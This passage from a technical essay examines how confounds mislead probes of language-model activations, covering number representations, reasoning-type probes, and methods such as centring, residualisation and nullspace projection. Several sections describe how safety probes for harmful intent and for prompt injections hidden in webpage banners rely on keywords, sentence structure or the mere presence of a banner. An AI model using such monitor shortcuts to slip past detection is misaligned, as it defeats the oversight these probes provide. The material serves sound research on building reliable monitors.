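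The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80 percent of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last one. If the model represented numbers as magnitudes, its errors would turn 833 into 831 more often than into 633.

None of this rules out a magnitude code. Identifying one value out of 2,000 requires great precision, so a model could represent approximate size well and still fail the test for the whole number. Levy and Geva acknowledge that other representations of numbers may exist alongside the digits.

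Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found signs that language models compare numbers both by size and as strings of digits. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then predicted the ratings from the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. The two distances together explained 73 percent of the variance, while the logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent and the string distance alone 21 percent. By subtraction, about 51 percent is explained only by the logarithmic distance, 12 percent only by the string distance, and 10 percent by either.

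Digit count varies less in this test than in the one with powers of ten, because both numbers have three digits in 81 percent of the pairs. But the other 19 percent include many of the pairs that are furthest apart on a logarithmic scale, so digit count may still have contributed to the result.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to read the logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with it and 0.39 with the string distance. The probe for string distance was less specific, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.53. The mixture of the two distances also affected the model's decisions. It was asked which of two concentrations was closer to a target, for example whether 685 or 791 was closer to 785, and it chose the one with more matching digits 37 percent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

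### Dividing the variance between magnitude and length

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared magnitude with digit count. The study took activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged them over five sentences and calculated the distance between every pair. Distances between the numbers' logarithms predicted these activation distances better than distances between the raw numbers did at all 16 layers in the second half of each model. With both log magnitude and digit count as predictors, log magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance and digit count explained 8 to 15 percent.

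This is the best evidence so far that the curve is more than an effect of length. Numbers of the same length have the same digit count, so whatever log magnitude explains beyond digit count must come largely from differences within each length. The result also held in Llama, where 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain it there.

The choice of numbers weakens the conclusion. Across the 26 values, log magnitude and digit count have a correlation of 0.93, which leaves little data to separate them. Almost all the larger values are also round. Every two-digit number except 15 is a multiple of ten, and every three-digit number except 150 is a multiple of 100. For these round numbers, length and first digit together determine magnitude. A model that represented length and first digit separately could therefore produce much of the same pattern, if it also placed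 small first digits further apart than large ones.

Cacioli planned to test number words such as "forty-seven" but did not, and notes that the analysis can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth kinds of compression. The models also show little sign of using the curve where it is clearest. In an early layer of Llama, moving activations along a magnitude direction changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as moving them along random directions. In a later layer, where the distances were most logarithmic, the ratio was only 1.2.

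Together, the studies make it likely that language models represent both individual digits and approximate magnitude on a compressed scale. The experiment with powers of ten would give much the same result if the models had no magnitude code, so most of the support comes from the later work. A cleaner test would compare three-digit numbers that are not round and share a first digit, such as 210 and 290.

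### One circle or ten separate points?

The objection about countries also applies to digits. If a model had ten unrelated directions, one for each digit, a probe could assign each direction a point on a circle and read the digit accurately, but the circle would come from the probe's labels.

Levy and Geva's intervention gives some evidence against this. They reversed the part of an activation that lies in the plane of a digit's circle, which should move the digit to the opposite point and change it by 5, turning 375 into 325. The model then gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close about half the time. If the ten digits instead had equally strong, unrelated directions, the same reversal would leave the original digit at 0.6 of its strength and raise the opposite one to only 0.4, so the model should usually still give the original digit.

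*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) proposes general tests for whether a feature with several dimensions is made of simpler ones. It defines a feature as reducible if some change of axes splits it into two parts of lower dimension that are either independent or never active together. If the parts are never active together, the feature is a mixture.

The separability index tests whether a feature splits into independent parts. It tries different rotations of the feature and finds the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other. A value near zero means the feature splits. Latitude and longitude would split if places filled a rectangular map evenly, so a model's map can be real and still count as two separate features.

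The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. For a feature f, the line is v·f + c = 0, with the direction v and constant c chosen to maximise that share. A point counts as close if |v·f + c| is less than 0.1 times the root mean square of v·f + c over all the points. If half the points lie on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, the index is at least 0.5. For points spread evenly around a circle, it is only about 0.22, because any straight line is close to only a small part of the circle. Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year that these tests did not break into simpler features.

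The tests can give different results in different spaces. Suppose a model has seven unrelated directions, one for each day of the week. In the full seven-dimensional space, the other six days have a value of zero along the Monday direction, so the index is at least 6/7, or 0.86, and correctly indicates a mixture. If a researcher projects the days onto a plane where they form a regular ring, no line comes close to more than two of the seven points. The index then falls to 2/7, or 0.29, and the seven separate features look like a single circle. A low index in a plane is therefore weak evidence for a circle unless the researcher has also checked the rest of the space for separate groups.

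### Comparing distances instead of directions

Cacioli's comparison of distances is an example of representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. A researcher calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, arranges the results in a matrix, and compares it with a theoretical matrix or one from another network. This avoids matching individual neurons, because rotating all the activations together leaves every distance unchanged.

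Subgroups affect these matrices as they affect slopes, because pairs from different groups can dominate the comparison. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that, even without subgroups, two networks can do the same task equally well and have very different matrices if the stimuli have a symmetry.

Their simplest example is a network of four neurons that encodes an angle. The neurons' preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the difference between the stimulus angle and its preferred angle, or zero if that cosine is negative. The four preferred angles can all shift together by an offset φ. The example compares the responses to stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, using the dot product as the measure of similarity.

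With φ = 0, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron, so neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0 and the four stimuli look like unrelated categories. With φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at a strength of 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli share one of these neurons, so their similarity is 0.5 and the matrix looks like a ring. In general, the similarity between neighbours is sin φ × cos φ. A linear readout can recover the angle perfectly at every offset, so the change in the matrix does not affect any task that treats all angles alike.

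Adding neurons reduces the effect if each neuron keeps the same range of angles. The variation in similarity falls from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can undo this reduction. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that in networks with 15 neurons, noisy training could align the neurons into four groups, and a penalty on activity could silence all but four.

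They also trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. Among those with 15 active neurons, the similarity of two test images correlated with the size of the offset (0.76), while the reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). A standard score for comparing networks fell steadily as their offsets moved apart (correlation −0.91), although the networks performed the same task.

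The result matters most for stimuli that form a cycle, such as orientations, and perhaps for days of the week or digits on a circle. It doesn't apply directly to Cacioli's number line, because the numbers from 1 to 1,000 have no comparable symmetry. The offset can also have meaning. For example, the angles the neurons prefer would matter in a task that singles out upright images.

A researcher can correct for the offset in the ring by testing many angles and averaging the similarity of all pairs that are 90 degrees apart. The average is about 0.32 whatever the offset. This requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is easy for rotated images but much harder for sentences.

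## What can a probe show when the nuisance variable and the label coincide?

A researcher who suspects a confound can usually check whether the probe still separates the label's values within each subgroup. This check is impossible if every positive example lies in one subgroup and every negative example in the other, which statisticians call complete confounding. Complete confounding is common in probing because datasets are often easiest to build by taking the positives from one existing collection and the negatives from another.

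### Why more data doesn't help

In the three-direction model, complete confounding means that n equals y in every example. The activation is then

activation = y·(a·u + b·v) + c·w + noise

When the label y and the nuisance variable n coincide, y·n is always 1, so the interaction is constant and the label and nuisance effects always change together. The difference of means is 2(a·u + b·v). A larger dataset makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't show how much each effect contributes. A network that responds only to the label and one that responds only to the nuisance variable can produce exactly the same data.

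If even 1 percent of each class comes from the other subgroup, a researcher can estimate the effects of the label y and the nuisance variable n separately, but needs about 25 times as many examples as with an even split to reach the same precision. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between y and n. It falls to 2.8 when 10 percent of each class comes from the other subgroup, and is infinite under complete confounding.

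Held-out data don't reveal the confound if they come from the same sources as the training data. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated this with gene activity data from a clinical trial. They divided samples into two groups at random, so there was no difference to find, and then added an artificial laboratory effect to every sample in one group. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest, gave an error rate of zero. On new data without the laboratory effect, the same classifiers were wrong about half the time. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes real clinical studies with this flaw, in which classifiers scored well but researchers eventually abandoned the data as useless.

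### Three reasoning types from three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case of complete confounding by testing whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. Researchers usually take the questions for each type from a different benchmark, and Sahoo and colleagues deliberately did the same, with 250 questions per type.

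| Type | Benchmark | Task | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a short passage | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

They ran the questions through Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe for reasoning type was close to chance in the early layers and reached 100 percent accuracy at layer 32. The activations for the three types also formed separate clusters, and less than 1.5 percent of points fell in another cluster's region. The clusters seemed to vary along different numbers of dimensions, with estimates of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6.

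None of this is evidence that the model distinguishes types of reasoning. Each type came from a different benchmark, so the dataset contains only three of the nine possible combinations of type and source. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100 percent, as it had to, because the two sets of labels divide the texts identically. Texts from different benchmarks would probably form separate clusters of different shapes regardless of the reasoning they required.

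The labels are also imperfect, since some ARC questions may mix several types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues point out that this makes perfect accuracy more suspicious. A probe that tracked the reasoning should sometimes disagree with the labels, whereas one that tracked the source would not.

Every prompt ended with the same words, so the activations at the last token start out almost identical. Information about the rest of the prompt, including its format, reaches that token only through the attention heads of later layers. Accuracy could therefore rise across layers because format information reaches the token, even if the model doesn't gradually work out which type of reasoning it needs.

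### What regressing out the source removes

To measure the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each activation from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected by chance. They concluded that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

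This conclusion doesn't follow, because source and reasoning type are the same variable in these data. Predicting the activations from the source is therefore the same as predicting them from the label. Subtracting that prediction gives all three types almost the same average activation, so logistic regression can't separate them, as in the earlier XOR example where the class averages were equal. The accuracy would have fallen in the same way even if the model had an entirely separate mechanism for each type of reasoning.

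Suppose a researcher takes French sentences from one newspaper and German sentences from another, then regresses the newspaper out of a model's activations. A linear probe for language would fall to chance accuracy, even though any competent language model distinguishes French from German.

In simulations, Soneson and colleagues tested this kind of correction by applying a standard tool for removing laboratory effects to completely confounded data. Classifiers trained on the corrected data often did much worse than chance in cross-validation, whether or not the groups truly differed. The tool makes each gene's average activity equal in the two groups across the whole dataset. So if a gene is slightly more active in group 2 in the training data, it must be slightly less active in group 2 in the test data, and a classifier that relies on it will tend to be wrong. A score at or below chance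 after such a correction is therefore no evidence that the groups are alike.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. That would remove less, but the result would still be hard to interpret. The source determines the number of options, so regressing out that number also removes the average difference between abductive questions and the rest. The response comes after the activation, so its length may depend on how the model reasons. Differences in topic and vocabulary would also remain. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options, a probe still separated them almost perfectly.

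One of their other checks seems to have gone wrong. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 percent, which they describe as partial separation, but that score is chance level. A working classifier should have reached about 67 percent by getting every two-option question right and half of the others.

### Reasoning traces and random directions

Sahoo and colleagues also report two results that don't depend on the regression. For the first, they classified the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. They wrote a description of each reasoning type, used the model's last layer to turn the descriptions and the written reasoning into vectors, and assigned each piece of reasoning to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the intended one 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Because the model also answered 86 percent of the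 questions correctly, they conclude that it uses a largely uniform strategy.

The agreement is low but clearly above chance, since the standard error with several hundred answers is only about two percentage points. It is unclear what score a model that does change its strategy should get. Without a test of the method on reasoning of a known type, a low score could mean either that the model reasons uniformly or that the comparison is too crude to detect the difference. A high score would also have been ambiguous, because the descriptions might match a benchmark's subject matter rather than the reasoning.

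The second result comes from steering. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types and added it to the layer 32 activations while the model answered up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. The model got 40.0 percent of them right, compared with an average of 31.7 percent across 20 random directions of the same length.

Judging by the random directions, almost any push of this size appears to change many of the answers, and some of the changed answers happen to be correct. Without this control, fixing 40 percent of the model's mistakes would look like strong evidence that the tested direction matters for reasoning.

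Sahoo and colleagues tested the difference by counting how many of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. With k such directions out of N, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). Five did, so the p-value is 6/21, or 0.286.

This experiment is too small to show that the direction has no effect. On 15 questions, the difference between 40.0 and 31.7 percent is about one question. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of layer may also matter. Sahoo and colleagues found that steering had larger effects in earlier layers, and in Othello-GPT, changing the board in the last two layers had no effect even though a probe could read it there almost perfectly.

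Complete confounding also affects the steering direction. The difference between two types' averages is a·u + b·v, up to scale, so if the benchmarks differ much more in format than in reasoning, steering mainly changes the apparent format. A failure to improve the answers would then be weak evidence about the reasoning direction u. A success would have been ambiguous too. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the difference between any two benchmarks might have a larger effect than a random direction. A stricter control than a random direction would be the difference between two benchmarks that require the same type of reasoning.

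The study gives good reason to discard the 100 percent accuracy as evidence for separate reasoning mechanisms, but it provides little evidence that such mechanisms don't exist.

### Keywords and harmful intent

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem when harmful prompts contain words such as "bomb" and harmless ones rarely do. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent in several language models and found that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. It concludes that the probes are largely sophisticated keyword counters.

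The fall is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words, but a probe that only counts alarming words should fall to an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0.10, when the words are removed. If neither class contains any, every prompt gets the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. For the AUROC to fall below 0.10 after the harmful prompts had lost all their alarming words, more than 80 percent of the harmless prompts would still have to contain some.

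With an AUROC this low, reversing the probe's output would give a good detector for these prompts, so the classes must still differ in some other way that pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Removing words might have caused this difference. For example, a harmful request without its key words may be a vague fragment that the probe scores as even more harmless than an ordinary harmless request. Alternatively, the effect of harmfulness on the score might depend on whether alarming words are present. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by deleting the same number of neutral words from both classes and checking whether the ranking still reverses.

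Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report low scores with a clearer cause in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so source and label coincided. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier using only counts of words and short phrases exceeded 95 percent in most cases.

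They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8 to 37 percent of these prompts correctly. A probe that relied on sentence structure would get nearly all of them wrong, because the altered prompts were all harmless but kept the structure of harmful ones. The low accuracy therefore does not mean that the probes ranked harmful and harmless prompts in reverse. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, which fits the explanation that the probes relied on sentence structure.

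The probes responded to alarming words as well as to structure. They flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing such words, such as how to kill a Python process. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives another example, in which most probes flagged a discussion of game strategy as harmful intent.

A network may still represent the real feature even if a probe has learned a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were at least 96 percent accurate on all four datasets tested. They take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. However, these were ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, so the models could have relied on the same cues as the probes. Asking the models about the altered prompts would have been a better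 test.

### Collecting the missing combinations

The remedy for complete confounding is to collect data in which every value of the label occurs with every value of the nuisance variable. *The Illusion of Intent* does this for vocabulary by pairing harmful and harmless prompts that share words but differ in intent. Counting words can't separate such a pair, so a probe that succeeds must be using something else. Unlike deleting words, pairing leaves both prompts intact. Standard probes did worse on these pairs, but training on pairs improved the results substantially in a pilot.

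Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how much we can learn by testing the missing combinations. They trained a probe on a model that uses websites by looking at screenshots. The probe detected malicious instructions in a banner on the page with an AUROC of 0.998, but every attack had a banner and the ordinary screenshots had none. The researchers therefore put harmless banners in the same places on the same screenshots and ran the same probe on them.

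| Banner | AUROC against screenshots without a banner | AUROC of the attacks against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, so it was mainly detecting banners with text. It ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones more often than not, so it may also have picked up some of their meaning. But that comparison used only 20 attacks and five different harmless instructions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for how often the malicious instruction ranked higher ran from 0.585 to 0.867.

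Suitable data are harder to find for reasoning types. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) uses artificial problems for all three types, but its deduction problems are logical formulas and its induction problems are number sequences, so type and format coincide again. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, with 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems built from the same terms. Half of each set are correct inferences, so both vocabulary and correctness are balanced across the two types.

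Some differences can't be varied independently of the label because they define it. Given the rule that all ravens are black, inferring "these birds are black" from "these birds are ravens" is deduction, and the reverse is abduction. A probe could tell the two apart by the order of the statements. Testing it on deductive and abductive problems of another form would help show whether it had learned more than this order.

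Crossing one nuisance variable with the label leaves others uncontrolled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on a dataset with alarming words in both classes. On a second dataset, whose harmless prompts were written differently, the probes' AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a classifier given only the text. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

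Complete confounding is much easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* recommends assigning samples to laboratory batches at random, and a researcher who writes new prompts can assign formats, topics and templates at random within each class. Random assignment may be impossible with existing datasets. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, a paper on combining data from many brain-imaging studies, argues that methods should then report the confounding instead of producing a corrected estimate.

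## How can a nuisance variable be balanced, subtracted or erased?

Some corrections for a nuisance variable change which inputs the probe sees, and others change the activations. The three-direction model shows what each correction does. Let truth be the label and sentence length the nuisance variable, with the same strengths as before (a = 1 for truth and b = 3 for length) and an added interaction of c = 0.5. Half the sentences are true, and 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones are long. The uncorrected difference of means is then

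2u + 2.4v + 0.2w

which is about 50 degrees away from the truth direction u. Truth moves the activation along u + 0.5w in long sentences and along u − 0.5w in short ones, and these two directions are 53 degrees apart. Most corrections remove all or nearly all of the part along v but leave the two subgroup directions about as far apart as they were.

### Crossed and matched data

In a crossed dataset, every combination of label and nuisance variable is equally common, so the difference of means is exactly 2u. Crossing doesn't change the activations, so a probe trained only on long sentences would still find u + 0.5w. Crossing also doesn't stop a classifier from tilting away from an overlapping length direction. That tilt caused an error of 39 degrees in the earlier example with balanced data.

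A researcher with an existing dataset can discard inputs until it is balanced. Suppose there are 100 true sentences, 80 of them long, and 100 false ones, 40 of them long. Keeping 40 long and 20 short sentences from each class gives both classes the same mix and leaves 120 sentences. The difference of means becomes 2u + 0.33w. The part along v is gone, but the part along w has grown because two thirds of the remaining sentences are long. To remove the part along w too, the researcher has to keep only 20 sentences for each combination of truth and length, or 80 in total.

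Discarding data does more harm when the groups differ strongly. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which discards many of the strongest and weakest people. The smaller sample reduces statistical power, and the model gets no training data from the ends of the range.

A dataset that is balanced as a whole can also become unbalanced under cross-validation, as Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach*. Suppose a dataset crosses length with truth and has two sentences of each combination, and a researcher trains on seven sentences and tests on the eighth. If the held-out sentence is long and true, the training set has one long true sentence and two long false ones, so a probe that uses only length will label the held-out sentence false. The same happens with every other sentence, so the probe's accuracy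 is 0 percent. Holding out one sentence of each combination together avoids the problem.

Görgen and colleagues recommend detecting such errors by running the same analysis, with the same folds, on the design variables themselves. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this check to two confounds, sex and recruitment site. For each correction method, it tests whether brain scans still predict sex and site, and whether sex and site alone predict drinking.

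### Higher scores after counterbalancing

Balancing existing data can raise a score when it should lower it. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, so brain size was a confound. It correlated with gender at about 0.6, and a classifier given only brain size reached an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall).

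They removed people from the sample until brain size was almost uncorrelated with gender, which left 117 of the 217 people for the analysis of grey matter and 131 for white matter. The score rose for many of the grey matter analyses, even though it should have fallen because the samples were smaller and the classifier could no longer use brain size.

Snoek and colleagues found that the people they had discarded were harder to classify than those they kept. In simulated data chosen to show a large effect, the classifier got 75 percent of the discarded examples wrong and 20 percent of the others, and discarding the first group raised its accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. They concluded that counterbalancing after the fact inflates scores.

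Discarding data doesn't have this effect by itself. In the three-direction model, dropping long true sentences at random leaves the remaining ones spread along u as before. If people are discarded based only on their gender and brain size, they can be harder to classify only if brain size is related to the other features within each gender. For example, men with large brains might look less typically male in other respects. Brain size would then have masked part of the difference between men and women, and matching would reveal it. Snoek and colleagues considered masking but decided that the increase was a bias. Their evidence that the discarded cases were hard to classify fits both explanations.

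In either case, the score is measured on an unusual sample of men with relatively small brains and women with relatively large ones. Snoek and colleagues report that performance outside the sample fell to chance. Their preprint also warns against matching before data collection, while the abstract of the 2019 published version warns only against counterbalancing after data collection. For probes, writing examples of the missing combinations is safer than discarding examples of the common ones.

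### Reweighting and resampling

Weighting keeps all the data. Each sentence gets a weight inversely proportional to how common its combination of length and truth value is. The weights here are 0.63 for long true sentences, 2.5 for short true ones, 1.25 for long false ones and 0.83 for short false ones. The weighted difference of means is 2u, as with crossed data. The estimate is as precise as one from about 154 balanced sentences, compared with the 80 left after discarding sentences to balance the data.

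Weighting relies on the few examples of a rare combination being typical of it. If only two of the true sentences were short, those two together would count as much as all the long true ones. Weighting can also have no effect on a classifier that separates its training data perfectly. In that case, logistic regression trained for long enough tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, and weighting doesn't change that direction because it doesn't move the points.

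Oversampling repeats the rare inputs and has much the same effect as weighting. All copies of an input must stay in the same fold, or the probe will be tested on some of the inputs it was trained on.

Researchers can also resample only the test set. This is useful in medical imaging, where patient groups often differ in several ways at once. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained probes on disease-detection networks and found that the probes could predict patients' age, race and sex. If patients of one race are older on average, a probe for race can get part of its score from age. Resampling the test set so that the groups have the same age distribution removes that advantage. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) resampled test sets from two public X-ray collections,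 CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and combined this with transfer learning and other methods to study how the encoding of race and sex relates to differences in performance between groups.

Resampling the test set corrects the score but doesn't change the probe. In the earlier example without an interaction, the difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and u itself were 72, 86 and 84 percent accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination, they would be 53, 82 and 84 percent accurate. The drop from 72 to 53 percent shows that the difference of means depends on length, but its direction is still 50 degrees away from u.

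### Subtracting each subgroup's mean

A researcher can also leave the sample unchanged and subtract the average activation of the long sentences from each long sentence's activation, and do the same for the short ones. This is called centring, and it completely removes the length offset, 3v or −3v.

Centring also removes part of the label. Two thirds of the long sentences are true, so their average includes 0.33u. Only a quarter of the short ones are true, so their average includes −0.5u. Before centring, the true sentences were at 1 along u and the false ones at −1. Afterwards, the positions are:

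| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| **Short** | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The difference of means is now 1.67u + 0.23w. In general, the part along u is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the label and the nuisance variable. Here r² is 1/6. If the label and the nuisance variable coincide, r² is 1 and nothing is left, which is why Sahoo and colleagues learned so little about reasoning from regressing out the source benchmark.

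If each subgroup contains both classes, the researcher can avoid the loss by subtracting the midpoint between each subgroup's true and false averages, which is 3v for the long sentences and −3v for the short ones. The difference of means is then 2u + 0.2w. Computing the midpoints requires labels for the training data, but correcting a new sentence requires only its length.

Neither version removes the interaction. Truth still moves the activation along u + 0.5w in one subgroup and u − 0.5w in the other. Centring can make matters worse if the label is an XOR. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe can recover a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Subtracting the average activation for black's turns and for white's turns would remove the difference in averages between them. If the activations carried no other information about whose turn it is, even a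 nonlinear probe would fail to recover the colour.

Centring is useful in multilingual models, where each language can have its own offset. Ogunade's within-language correlations apply the same idea to statistics instead of whole activations. To centre the activations, a researcher would subtract each language's average activation from the activations for sentences in that language. If the sentences are translations of the same texts, the averages differ only because of language and translation. But if the Hausa sentences come from news and the Yoruba ones from religious texts, the averages also differ in topic, and centring removes some of the information about topic. Centring also can't align a truth direction that points differently in each language, and it provides no average for a language that wasn't in the data.

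### Residualisation

Many nuisance variables, such as length in tokens, have more than two values. Residualisation handles these by using a linear regression to predict each entry of the activation from the nuisance variables, then subtracting the prediction. For a variable with two values, this is the same as subtracting each subgroup's mean, so it has the same drawbacks. It also assumes that the nuisance variable has a linear effect, so if the effect of length levels off in long texts, some of that effect remains in the activation.

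The researcher should fit the regression on the training data only. In Snoek and colleagues' brain scans, regressing out brain size across the whole dataset pushed many scores significantly below chance. They reproduced this with random data that did not predict the label. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of features and the correlation between confound and label, reaching 0 percent with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation.

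The cause is the same as in Soneson and colleagues' simulations. After a correction across the whole dataset, any chance correlation between a feature and the label in the training data tends to reverse in the test data.

When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression within each training fold and applied it to the held-out people, accuracy on the random data returned to 50 percent. On the real scans, accuracy was lower than without a correction but still clearly above chance.

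The mistake may have affected a published result. Snoek and colleagues recount that Todd and colleagues reported in 2013 that, after regressing reaction time out of the whole dataset, they could no longer decode from much of the brain which rule a person was following. Woolgar and colleagues later accounted for reaction time at an earlier stage of the analysis and found that many brain regions still carried information about the rule.

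Even when the regression is fitted correctly, the drop in score doesn't measure how much of the original score came from the confound. In Snoek and colleagues' data, gender and brain size correlated at 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the type of scan. By the 1 − r² formula, the regression would remove 35 to 42 percent of any difference between men and women that had nothing to do with brain size. The score therefore falls partly because the confound is removed and partly because some genuine signal is lost.

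### When removing a confound adds information

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) found that regressing out a confound can make it easier for nonlinear classifiers to predict, even when the regression is fitted within folds. One test used the label itself as the confound, so a perfect correction would have left nothing to predict. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, a small decision tree's AUROC instead rose from 0.75 before the correction to 0.98 after it.

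They then shuffled the features before the regression, which destroyed any relationship with the label. The AUROC was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the correction had added information about the label to the features.

Subtracting each subgroup's average can reveal the subgroup when a feature has few possible values. Suppose an entry is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in short sentences and 0.51 in long ones. After the subtraction, it is −0.50 or 0.50 in short sentences and −0.51 or 0.49 in long ones. A decision tree can now tell from this entry whether a sentence is short or long, even though both groups now average 0. Skewed features can have a similar effect, because subtracting different averages shifts the subgroups' distributions relative to each other.

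Across ten standard datasets, the same correction raised the scores of decision trees on eight, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and nonlinear support vector machines on five. Logistic regression did worse after the correction, as expected. When simulated confounds were only partly correlated with the label, random forests showed signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets.

The effect also appeared in a realistic application, when Hamdan and colleagues tried to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.86. With depression as the only confound, it rose to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they had shuffled the features first. Someone who saw only the corrected score might have concluded that the confounds had been hiding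 a clear sign of ADHD. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller increase after removing sex, age and education, and also attributes it to leakage.

Most probes are linear, and Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models, although they don't rule it out. The risk is greater for nonlinear probes, especially on features that are zero for most inputs. A researcher can check for leakage by shuffling the activations across inputs, applying the correction and training the probe again. A score above chance is evidence of leakage, but shuffling can also destroy the differences in distribution that cause the leak, so a score at chance doesn't rule it out.

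### Erasing a direction with repeated probes

Centring and residualisation require the nuisance variable's value for every new input. Erasure methods instead learn a fixed transformation of the activation, which works even when that value is unknown.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the nuisance variable and removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights. It repeats both steps on what is left until a linear probe can no longer predict the variable.

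*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that erasing a nuisance variable with a probe can go wrong even under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that separate entries of the activation represent the nuisance variable and the label, and that the nuisance variable's entries alone predict it perfectly. A probe for the nuisance variable then gains no accuracy from the label's entries, but it may still use them if they widen the gap between the subgroups.

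Four invented sentences show how. Each activation has one entry for length and one for truth:

- long and true: (1, 0.5)
- long and false: (3, −0.5)
- short and false: (−1, −0.5)
- short and true: (−3, 0.5)

Length and truth are perfectly crossed, and the sign of the first entry always gives the length. The closest long and short sentences are the long true sentence and the short false sentence, so the widest gap between long and short lies along the line joining them. That line has direction (2, 1), which is tilted 27 degrees from the length axis towards truth. When INLP removes this direction, the two sentences land on the same point, and no later step can separate them.

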